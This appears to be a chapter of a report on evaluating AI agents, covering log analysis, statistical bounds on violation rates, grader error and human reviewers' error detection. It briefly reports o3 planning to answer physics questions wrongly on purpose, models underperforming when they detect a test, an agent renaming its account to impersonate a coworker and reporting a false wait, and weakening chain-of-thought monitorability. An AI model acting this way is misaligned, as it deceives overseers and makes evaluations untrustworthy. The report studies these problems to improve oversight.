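"Directly" means the log contains the information, and "partly" means the reviewer still has to interpret it. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment and have not yet tested whether the extra evidence leads reviewers to approve fewer faulty changes.

### What pass rates hide

Logs can also show that a success rate is misleading. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* demonstrates this with the airline customer service test from the τ-bench benchmark. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. The paper examines results on 50 tasks for 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The score, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would complete the same task five times out of five.

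The researchers first used the logs to look for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then read the logs with the policy and the expected answer, and judged whether the agent should have passed. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50:

- nine conflicted with the airline's policy
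- eight gave ambiguous instructions
- eight had database or grading errors, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin

Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty half (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost always fail would have raised the average by a similar amount, so the higher score isn't evidence that the tasks were faulty. The evidence is the hand checks, which matched a separate Amazon team's review of the same tasks on 41 of the 50.

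The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are a small sample for comparing two models, and a language model identified the cases. But a manager choosing a refund agent would want to know about a difference like this, which the pass rate doesn't show.

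### The model's reasoning as evidence

Some logs include reasoning text that the model wrote before it acted, which can reveal an intention that the actions alone would not. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. Without that text, wrong answers would have looked like a lack of ability.

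The model writes its own reasoning text, so that text has the same weakness as a self-report. The log can establish that the model produced the words, but not that they describe what led to the action. Estes and colleagues would label such text as the agent's explanation, to keep it separate from observed facts. A written plan to break a rule is a strong reason to investigate, but reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), with contributors from several AI companies and research institutes, recommended monitoring reasoning text but warned that some misbehavior would go unnoticed and that the method might not stay effective.

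More recent evidence supports that warning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, based on tests of models before their release, that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. For example, visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what a model is doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Reviewers therefore have more reason to rely on records of actions and effects, since the absence of a problem from the reasoning text is less reassuring.

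### Logs that are too long to read

A log may contain very few important entries. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the log's 201 events, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

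Other logs are far longer. Wang and colleagues excluded seven that exceeded 200,000 characters, reasoning that neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass. At six characters a word, 200,000 characters is about 33,000 words, which takes more than two hours to read.

Reviewers therefore depend on models to condense logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* acknowledges that having the best models read million-token logs (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) several times can also be too expensive. It argues that reading existing logs still usually costs less than running more tests.

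Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of 95 failed runs (72%), the log already held evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. Here too, though, a language model read the logs, and the study doesn't report how often people would have agreed with the model.

Researchers who have checked model readers have found mixed results. In the airline study, GPT-5 identified 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 24 and wrongly flagged nine. Such readers can help narrow a search if a person then examines what they flag. Both models erred by being too strict, unlike the lenient judge that approved unsupported claims in coding sessions, so a team can't assume that a model reader will err in one particular direction.

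Dai and colleagues tested how well models could read coding logs. With the logs, three models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But between 4% and 15% of the passages they cited did not appear in the material. They also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. A simple program could catch the invented quotations. Estes and colleagues propose that every item in a condensed log cite its source entry, and that software confirm that the entry exists and contains the quoted words. A person would still have to judge whether the entry supports the conclusion.

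## What the numbers in a statistical profile support

Nobody will read 3,000 logs, even condensed ones, before deciding whether to approve the refund agent. The manager relies on the line at the top of the dashboard: "3,000 refund requests, 98% resolved correctly, 0 policy violations". Suppose every figure is accurate and the retailer expects 200,000 requests in the coming year. Estimating how the agent will handle those requests from its trial results takes some arithmetic and several assumptions.

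### What a clean record rules out

An agent that occasionally breaks the policy can complete a trial without breaking it. If it violates the policy in a share p of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of no violations in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 tasks has a 74% chance of showing no violations. At 1 in 1,000 the chance is 5%, and at 1 in 500 it is about 0.2%.

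The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean trial would have had only a 5% chance:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.0998\%$$

An agent that violates a rule on about 1 in 1,000 tasks has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a violation. That rate is 1 minus the 3,000th root of 0.05. (Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives almost the same answer, a shortcut known as the rule of three.) At 200,000 tasks a year, it would mean about 200 violations a year. The agent may commit far fewer, or none, but the trial can't rule out 200.

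Showing that violations are rarer takes many more trials. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it takes 2,995 trials without a violation to support a rate below 1 in 1,000, and 299,572 to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. The retailer has just enough to make the first claim. At 200,000 requests a year, it would need about 18 months without a violation to make the second.

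Kaur also measures how much evidence a clean record provides by comparing how likely the record is at a given violation rate and at half that rate. For the refund agent, 3,000 clean tasks are about 4.5 times as likely if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 as if it is 1 in 1,000, so the record helps distinguish between those rates. But the same record is only 1.5% more likely at 1 in 200,000 than at 1 in 100,000. The manager learns almost nothing about violations that rare from a clean trial, and would learn much more from seeing a violation.

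The bound also assumes that the retailer fixed the trial's dates in advance. Suppose the agent violates the policy once in 1,000 tasks, and the team runs ten separate trials of 3,000 tasks. The chance that at least one trial shows no violations is about 40%. If the team shows the manager only that trial, the calculation above no longer holds. Testers who want to stop as soon as the results look good enough need a method that allows this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a running upper bound on the chance of meeting a failure not seen before, and the bound stays valid whenever the testers stop. In its simplest form, the method still assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from one population.

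### When the detector misses violations

If the retailer's checking program finds only half of the policy violations, the rate of detected violations is half the true rate. The trial puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the detected rate, so the true rate could be as high as 0.2%, or 400 violations a year.

That calculation works only if someone has tested the program on known violations and measured what share it catches. Without that measurement, a count of zero sets no upper bound on violations, because a program that never finds anything would also report zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a similar case in a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automated gate recorded no failures in 100 test conversations, but a person who read the same conversations confirmed 23 separate defects.

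The cause was mostly how the developers had connected the parts. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also scored each conversation and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220, but the gate never used its scores or notes. The model had no category for errors in the cart or the confirmation step, so it scored 113 of its 114 notes about these errors under "brand voice". The researchers had generated conversations with many difficult cases, so ordinary traffic might contain fewer defects, but a 0% failure rate from that gate would be equally uninformative there.

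### When the tasks resemble each other

Suppose that a faulty batch of lamps accounts for hundreds of the retailer's requests. If the agent handles one of them properly, it will probably handle the rest properly too, so the later ones add little evidence. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of tasks in each group of similar ones, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tasks. If the 3,000 requests consist of 60 kinds with 50 requests each, and the agent always treats requests of the same kind alike, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 50, so the trial is equivalent to 60 independent tasks. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9 and the trial is equivalent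 to about 508 independent tasks.

| Assumption | 95% upper bound | Violations a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks, perfect detector | 0.10% | 200 |
| Detector finds half of violations | 0.20% | 400 |
| Trial worth 508 independent tasks | 0.59% | about 1,200 |
| Trial worth 60 independent tasks | 4.9% | about 9,700 |
| Worth 60 tasks, and detector finds half | 9.7% | about 19,500 |

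Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the bound is only a rough fix, because the design effect corrects the spread of an average, not the chance of a clean record. A statistician would model the dependence directly. Still, similar tasks certainly make a clean record easier to get. The manager can't estimate ρ from the violations, because the count is zero for every task and so doesn't vary. The 60 requests that the agent resolved wrongly are a better guide. If 50 of them concern the same product, the tasks are far from independent.

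Strong dependence between test questions occurs in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of how well models recommend industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Its design effect was about 40, so the full set gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this dependence raised the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also found dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks.

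More requests of the same kinds would not help the retailer much. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes this point about tests of language models, whose precision depends on the number of sources the problems come from as well as the number of problems. When there are only a few groups, even the standard corrections for grouping understate the uncertainty.

### When the grader makes mistakes

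The "98% resolved correctly" figure comes from a grader, perhaps a language model, that flagged 60 of the 3,000 resolutions as wrong. Suppose the grader's sensitivity (the share of wrong resolutions it flags) is 0.7 and its specificity (the share of correct resolutions it passes) is 0.99.

The flagged cases are then a mixture of real errors and false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relationship:

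$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.02 + 0.99 - 1}{0.7 + 0.99 - 1} \approx 1.45\%$$

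The top line removes the 1% of false alarms that this grader would raise even if the agent made no mistakes. The bottom line is the difference between how often the grader flags a wrong resolution (70%) and a correct one (1%). In whole cases, the trial looks like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly resolved | 30 | 13 | 43 |
| Correctly resolved | 30 | 2,927 | 2,957 |
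| Total | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

The headline figure is nearly right, since the agent resolved about 98.6% of cases correctly. But the list of errors behind it is inaccurate, because half of the flagged cases are false alarms and the grader passed 13 cases in which the customer got a wrong result.

The corrected rate is also fragile. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring sensitivity and specificity on cases that people have labeled, and reporting a confidence interval. Suppose the retailer's grader wrongly flags two of 200 resolutions that people have labeled correct. The measured false-alarm rate is then 1% (a specificity of 99%), but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. At the low end, the agent's true error rate would be about 2.7%. At any false-alarm rate of 2% or more, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so every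 flag could be false. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the grader flags wrong and correct cases almost equally often, because the formula's denominator is then small. If the grader flags nothing, as the coffee brand's gate did, the formula can't recover a rate.

The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on every kind of case. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a model's accuracy on 164 labeled pairs, applied the result to 65,704 pairs, and lists this assumption as a limitation. A retailer would make the same assumption if it labeled only lamp refunds and applied the grader's measured accuracy to furniture refunds.

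A sensitivity of 0.7 may be too high for a model that has little evidence to judge from. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge answers in a single call, without showing it the correct answer. It approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the task and the model that had answered. On programming problems, where it could not run the code, it approved 91.5% of the solutions, but only 64.6% passed the tests. On a set of film recommendations, it approved 73.6%, very close to the true accuracy of 75.2%, because its wrong approvals and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out. Only 60% of its verdicts were right, and a manager who compared only the totals would miss these errors. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, and the work on coding agents' self-reports found that newer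 models with a good checklist do better.

### What reading a few logs can find

The manager could read some logs instead of relying on the grader. Suppose that six of the 3,000 contain a serious mistake, such as a refund to the wrong customer, and that the manager picks 50 at random. Each bad log has a 50 in 3,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{50}{3000}\right)^{6} \approx 10\%$$

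Nine times out of ten, the manager would read 50 clean logs and be reassured. (The formula is slightly off because the manager doesn't read the same log twice.) The manager would have to read about 1,180 logs for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. That would take about 128 hours at six and a half minutes per log, the fastest average that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recorded for judging a finished answer. These figures assume that the manager recognizes every bad log on reading it. If the manager notices only half of them, the chance of finding one in 50 logs falls from 10% to about 5%.

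If a reviewer checks 50 of 3,000 logs and finds no problems, it's unlikely that more than about 170 of the 3,000 are bad. That is enough to detect an agent that fails constantly, but it doesn't help with one that fails rarely and does serious harm when it fails.

A manager with time to read 50 logs will usually find more mistakes by reading the largest refunds, the cases in which a tool returned an error, and the cases that customers reopened than by choosing all 50 at random. The share of mistakes in such a selection isn't an estimate of the share in the whole trial, so it shouldn't go on the dashboard as one. It also makes sense to include some cases that the grader passed, because mistakes found there are of a kind that the grader overlooks. With 13 wrong resolutions among 2,940 passed cases, a random 50 would include at least one about 20% of the time.

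### Equal rates, unequal losses

A success rate counts every failure equally, however serious it is. Suppose two refund agents each get 60 of 3,000 requests wrong, so both have a 98% success rate. The first agent's mistakes cost $20 each, or $1,200 in total. The second makes 59 mistakes of that size and also sends $50,000 to the wrong account, for a total of $51,180.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. It also notes that a coding agent that fails a test because of a syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a branch of the code.

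Weighting failures by severity can still hide a rare, costly one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Its safety score subtracts the violation rate times the average weight from 1. If the $20 mistakes count as low-severity violations and the $50,000 one as high, the first refund agent scores 0.9950 and the second 0.9948. The scores are so close because the $50,000 mistake counts only as much as four $20 mistakes, and the second agent made 59 of those. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging would obscure rare catastrophic failures, but averaging can also obscure them within the safety score, so a manager needs to see the worst cases individually.

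Even a list of the worst cases includes only what happened during the trial. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), agents commonly have heavy-tailed severity, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. If the refund agent makes a $50,000 mistake once in 10,000 tasks, the retailer should expect about 20 such mistakes a year, costing $1 million. But a trial of 3,000 tasks has a 74% chance of containing none, and the average loss in such a trial would look tiny. A cap on refund size, enforced by the payment system, would limit these losses, which a longer trial could not do.

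Two agents whose failures are equally frequent and costly can still differ in how easily staff can manage those failures. If an agent always fails on orders paid partly by gift card, the retailer can solve the problem by sending those orders to staff. The retailer can't do this for an agent that fails on 2% of all requests with no pattern. Rabanser and colleagues therefore run each task several times, which shows whether an agent fails on particular tasks or at random. After a single pass through 3,000 requests, someone would have to look for what the failures have in common to tell the difference.

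### Whether next year resembles the trial

All of these calculations assume that next year's tasks will be drawn from the same population as the trial's tasks. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking test conditions to real use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures may be concentrated in cases that the test almost never included. Kaur also compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries.

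If the retailer starts selling furniture in January, and furniture makes up 10% of next year's requests, the trial provides no bound for 20,000 of the 200,000 tasks. The trial also contains no evidence about how the agent would use tools it didn't have then, such as one for changing a customer's address.

A change of model can reduce the evidence without anyone noticing. Suppose the vendor switched to a new version for only the last 300 requests of the trial. The upper bound for the new version alone is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%, ten times the bound for the whole trial. The manager can pool the results from the two versions only by assuming that they behave alike. Hsu and colleagues observe that a deployment can drift outside its limits in this way without the institution making a decision about it.

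Users change too, and some will try more than once. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what a test record with no successes supports when an agent repeatedly attempts a dangerous task with several steps. In their example, the task has four steps, and testers start the agent ten times at each step without a single success. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

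The same reasoning could apply to a customer who tries to talk the refund agent into an improper payment. A customer who has to start a new conversation after each refusal poses less risk than one who can continue from the last concession. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that their result also assumes that success rates in real use are no higher than those measured from the prepared starting points, which the test doesn't check.

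An agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and points out that a clean result from such a model is weaker evidence than the formulas imply. More test cases don't solve this, because the model could behave differently on all of them than it would in real use. A trial on real customer requests probably contains fewer signs of a test than a scripted benchmark, which is one reason to prefer it.

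### Certifying answers by asking repeatedly

Some recent methods offer a formal guarantee in place of a plain success rate. The one that Mouzouni published in February 2026 and revised in November needs no access to a model's internals. It uses conformal calibration, a technique that turns past errors into a guarantee about new cases. Applied to the refund agent, with invented results, it would work as follows:

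1. The retailer collects 99 past requests and has the agent decide each one ten times in a simulation. Each decision is to pay, to refuse or to pass the case to staff.
2. It ranks the decisions for each request by how often the agent made them.
3. A person marks the highest-ranked decision that is acceptable. Suppose it is in first place for 92 requests, second place for five and third place for two.
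4. The retailer chooses how often it will tolerate a miss, say 10%. It multiplies 99 + 1 by 0.9 to get 90, lists the 99 ranks from lowest to highest, and reads off the 90th. That rank is 1.

For a new request, the retailer then needs to consider only the agent's most frequent decision. If it tolerated misses only 5% of the time, it would use the 95th rank, which is 2, and consider the two most frequent decisions.

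The method guarantees that, with a probability of at least 90% (or 95% in the stricter version), the resulting set contains an acceptable decision or carries a warning that the right one may not be among those the agent gave. This holds however bad the agent is, because a bad agent gets larger sets and more warnings. Mouzouni also reports a "reliability level", which is the number of requests with an acceptable decision in first place divided by the total plus one. In this example it is 92/100, or 92%. This estimate could be too high, so Mouzouni also gives a lower bound, which would be about 87% here.

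In tests of five models on five benchmarks, reliability levels ranged from 66.5% to 96.8%. The highest figure is somewhat doubtful because GPT-4.1 both answered the questions and judged the answers, without an answer key. The warning was also imprecise. When the method keeps two answers and the model has given the same one ten times, the warning takes the second place, even if the model's answer is right. On three of the benchmarks, GPT-4.1's results carried the warning for 72% to 90% of the items.

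The guarantee assumes that the labeled cases and the new ones are exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together and dealt them out. A model update breaks this assumption, as does a set of hand-picked cases or a customer who adapts to the agent's weak points. The guarantee also applies to the average over all cases, so the agent may do much worse on difficult ones. Very low error rates require many labeled requests, and tolerating one miss in 1,000 would take at least 999. Mouzouni's experiments used single questions rather than agents that act over many steps, so for now the method is better suited to checking a refund agent's decisions than its conduct over many steps.

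### How people read the figures

A correct bound helps only if the manager reads it correctly, and research on charts gives some reason to doubt that this will happen. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) reviews the known misreadings. People treat every value within an error bar as equally likely, or ignore the uncertainty shown. Experts make mistakes too, such as confusing confidence intervals with standard errors, which are narrower. Leaving the uncertainty out doesn't solve the problem, because readers then imagine a spread of their own.

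Showing uncertainty can also change people's confidence in a decision without improving the decision. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who plan nurses' shifts were less confident when a forecast included its uncertainty, and their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task. Earlier studies had found that such displays raise confidence, so the effect seems to depend on the users and the chart. *UncertaintyVis* (2026), a study with twelve participants, found that adding charts to text made readers more confident in their interpretation whether or not they became more accurate.

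None of these studies tested dashboards for AI agents, but they suggest that a manager's confidence after looking at one is poor evidence of understanding. A sentence such as "this trial cannot rule out 200 violations a year" may be safer than an error bar around zero, since it requires no chart reading and gives the number of possible violations that the manager has to accept or refuse.

### Questions to ask about a reported rate

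Kaur looked through nine public documents in which AI developers describe safety tests, and found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. Developers already hold most of the missing information when they run a test, and a retailer's team would too. A reviewer can therefore reasonably ask for it:

- What exactly counts as a success or a violation, how many were there, and out of how many tasks?
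- Who or what checked the tasks, and what share of known errors does that checker find?
- How often does the checker flag a case that is in fact correct?
- How many different kinds of task were there, and how many tasks belonged to the most common kind?
- Who chose the dates, and did the team run any other trials?
- What is the upper bound on the violation rate, as a number of violations a year at the expected volume?
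- What were the most expensive failures, and what is the largest loss that the agent's permissions allow?
- How many of the tasks used the model version, tools and policy that will be in force next year?
- What share of next year's tasks will be of a kind that the trial did not include?

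## Whether people find errors in traces and summaries

The estimate of what a manager would find in 50 logs assumed that anyone who reads a bad log recognizes it as bad. Researchers test this assumption by giving people work that contains known errors and counting how many they catch. In recent experiments, people caught roughly 40% to 70% of the errors on average, and their confidence was often a poor predictor of whether they had caught one.

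### Supervising an agent while it works

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran three studies of the browser agent Magentic-UI, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and ask for corrections. The researchers then checked each result, allowing for any changes the participant had made to the task.

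| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family | 12 | 10 |

The one wrong pizza order was the cart described earlier, where the trace listed three added items and the browser held two.

The aquarium task asked how much a family of four would save with annual passes if they visited four times in a year. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Two others noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. They asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

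The ten wrong results are failures of a person and an agent working together, and they can't all be counted as errors that people overlooked. Some participants saw a problem but couldn't fix it, and others saw one but didn't mind. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough.

People may also stop following an agent before it finishes. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines use the coding agent Cline to write a script that copies data between Excel files. All four studied the request carefully, and three closely read their conversation with the agent about its plan. While Cline wrote and ran the code, two looked around the room. Another said, "I'm not reading all of that." Afterwards, none could say how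 many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did.

Remembering the number of functions tests attention rather than the ability to find errors, and the researchers planted no errors. The engineer who declined to read the text was the one who noticed inconsistencies in the output and kept prompting until the result was right. He could do this because the output was a spreadsheet he could open. A fault in the code that didn't change this spreadsheet would have been much harder to notice.

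It may be easier to prevent bad actions than to get people to stop them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the arrangements built around a plan, but those arrangements did not improve intervention to the same degree once such an action was visible. Participants' comments suggested that they intervened when they recognized that a moment called for their judgment, and that having the controls to intervene was not enough.

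### Judging a finished answer

Most reviewers come to the work after the agent has stopped. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct. Each participant used three hand-made summaries of the trace:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps
- a short text that justified the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots
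- a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest passes

The full trace was available beside each summary.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognized | Right answers recognized | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

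The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the checklist may have done best because its tasks were easier. Participants also spent longer with the checklist and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. They may have caught more errors because the checklist confused them enough to make them look at the full trace. One participant said the checklist was not intuitive and that they mainly had to go through the whole trace instead.

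The third study was a fairer test. The researchers combined the checklist with a short account of what the agent did, and linked each requirement and assumption to the matching passages and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this interface and half with an imitation of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces.

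Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace (35 of 48 judgments correct) and 77% with the new interface (37 of 48). The estimated effect was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have made people noticeably more accurate, somewhat less accurate or neither. The paper's averages imply that both extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers. Participants accepted 22 of the 24 right answers with the ordinary trace and all 24 with the new interface. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each.

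Participants seemed to catch errors faster with the new interface, taking an average of 230 seconds when they caught one, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary trace, but the interval for this difference also includes zero. Participants could use a web browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. The researchers think this may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar, since someone who repeats the task depends less on the summary.

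*HANSEL* (2026) reports a similar experiment by a different team. Fourteen people checked a web agent's answers, half of which were wrong, and had to submit the right answer, which is harder than rejecting a wrong one. A new interface reopened the web pages the agent had relied on and highlighted the evidence. Participants who got the answer right took an average of 130 seconds with this interface, compared with 168 seconds with an ordinary display of the steps and source links. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases (68%) with the new interface and 17 of 28 (61%) with the ordinary display. The researchers found no significant difference in overall accuracy.

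Participants nevertheless felt that the interface helped them find problems, with their average rating on this point rising from 2.57 to 4.00 out of 5. A company that chose a review tool by asking reviewers which one helped them would probably choose one like this, but the evidence so far is stronger that it saves time than that it helps reviewers catch more errors.

### Why a wrong answer can look right

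Participants who accepted a wrong answer often relied on the agent's reasonable-looking process, which is weak evidence that each step worked. If half of an agent's answers are wrong, and a sensible list of steps accompanies 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones, seeing a sensible list should raise a reviewer's estimate that the answer is right from 50% to only about 53%. A flowchart of a run in which the agent guessed the youth ticket price looks almost the same as a flowchart of a successful run.

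Supporting evidence can mislead in a similar way. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote that all the information needed to confirm it was visible. But the screen showed only what the agent had found, and the error could lie in something the agent had never looked for. Another participant complained that they couldn't tell whether the agent's search was complete and could only check whether certain facts were right.

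In the third study, the new interface also put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent said it had met. The researchers added these marks by hand, following the agent's account even if it was wrong. If a refund agent misread an order date, for example, a check beside "within the refund period" would look like independent confirmation but only repeat the misreading. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the marks made people more confident, but they didn't test an interface without them.

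People also tend to check what is easy to check. Most participants in the third study verified the agent's arithmetic, and some then missed an error elsewhere. This habit seems common. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 11 of 16 spreadsheet users said they double-check an AI system's calculations by hand. Checking the calculations would not have caught the aquarium error, because an agent can add up four visits correctly using a guessed ticket price.

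Many reviewers have no way of redoing the work, and Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people in that position. They gave 125 high school graduates a model's answers to problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam, half of them wrong. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each of five groups saw something different alongside the answer. The paper's accuracy figures imply these results:

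| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| The model's reasoning text | 76% | 45% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 65% | 48% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% |

The reasoning text and the one-sided argument made people more willing to accept answers, but no better at rejecting wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this is weak, because overall accuracy was 60% both for that group and for the group that saw the reasoning text, and the six-point gain in wrong answers rejected could be chance with about 25 people in a group. Still, asking for the case against an answer takes little effort, and it was the only addition that came with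 a visible gain in errors caught.

### Errors that pass the visible checks

Software reviewers have an advantage over someone checking a ticket price because they can run the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether running the code is enough to catch errors. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to run supplied tests before submitting each piece of code, and the instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made the tests fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two. A silent defect is an error in work that looks finished and passes the visible checks.

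Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The share fixed rose with skill, from 17% for the six beginners to 39% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% for the seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In one task, the agent had to total each member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations, but its code ignored refunds too. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this error, nor would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a $40 charge followed by a $40 refund would expose it, because the code gives a balance of $40 instead of zero.

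The researchers traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| How the attempt ended | Number |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk that was not the defect | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
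| The participant fixed the defect after a check specific to the task | 26 |
| The participant fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

Very few participants skipped checking altogether, but 29 of the 43 failures came before the participant had tested anything specific to the task. A typical general check was to rerun an existing example or ask the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Someone counting actions would have seen most participants reviewing the code. Participants who fixed a defect spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

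Participants also spent longer on the defects they fixed, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those they missed. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that more time would have helped them find the others. Time alone was not enough on the hardest task, where the agent's code merged two classes if one started exactly when the other ended. Only one of twelve participants found that error, though they spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task. Nine of twelve found the error in the refund task, on which they spent less time.

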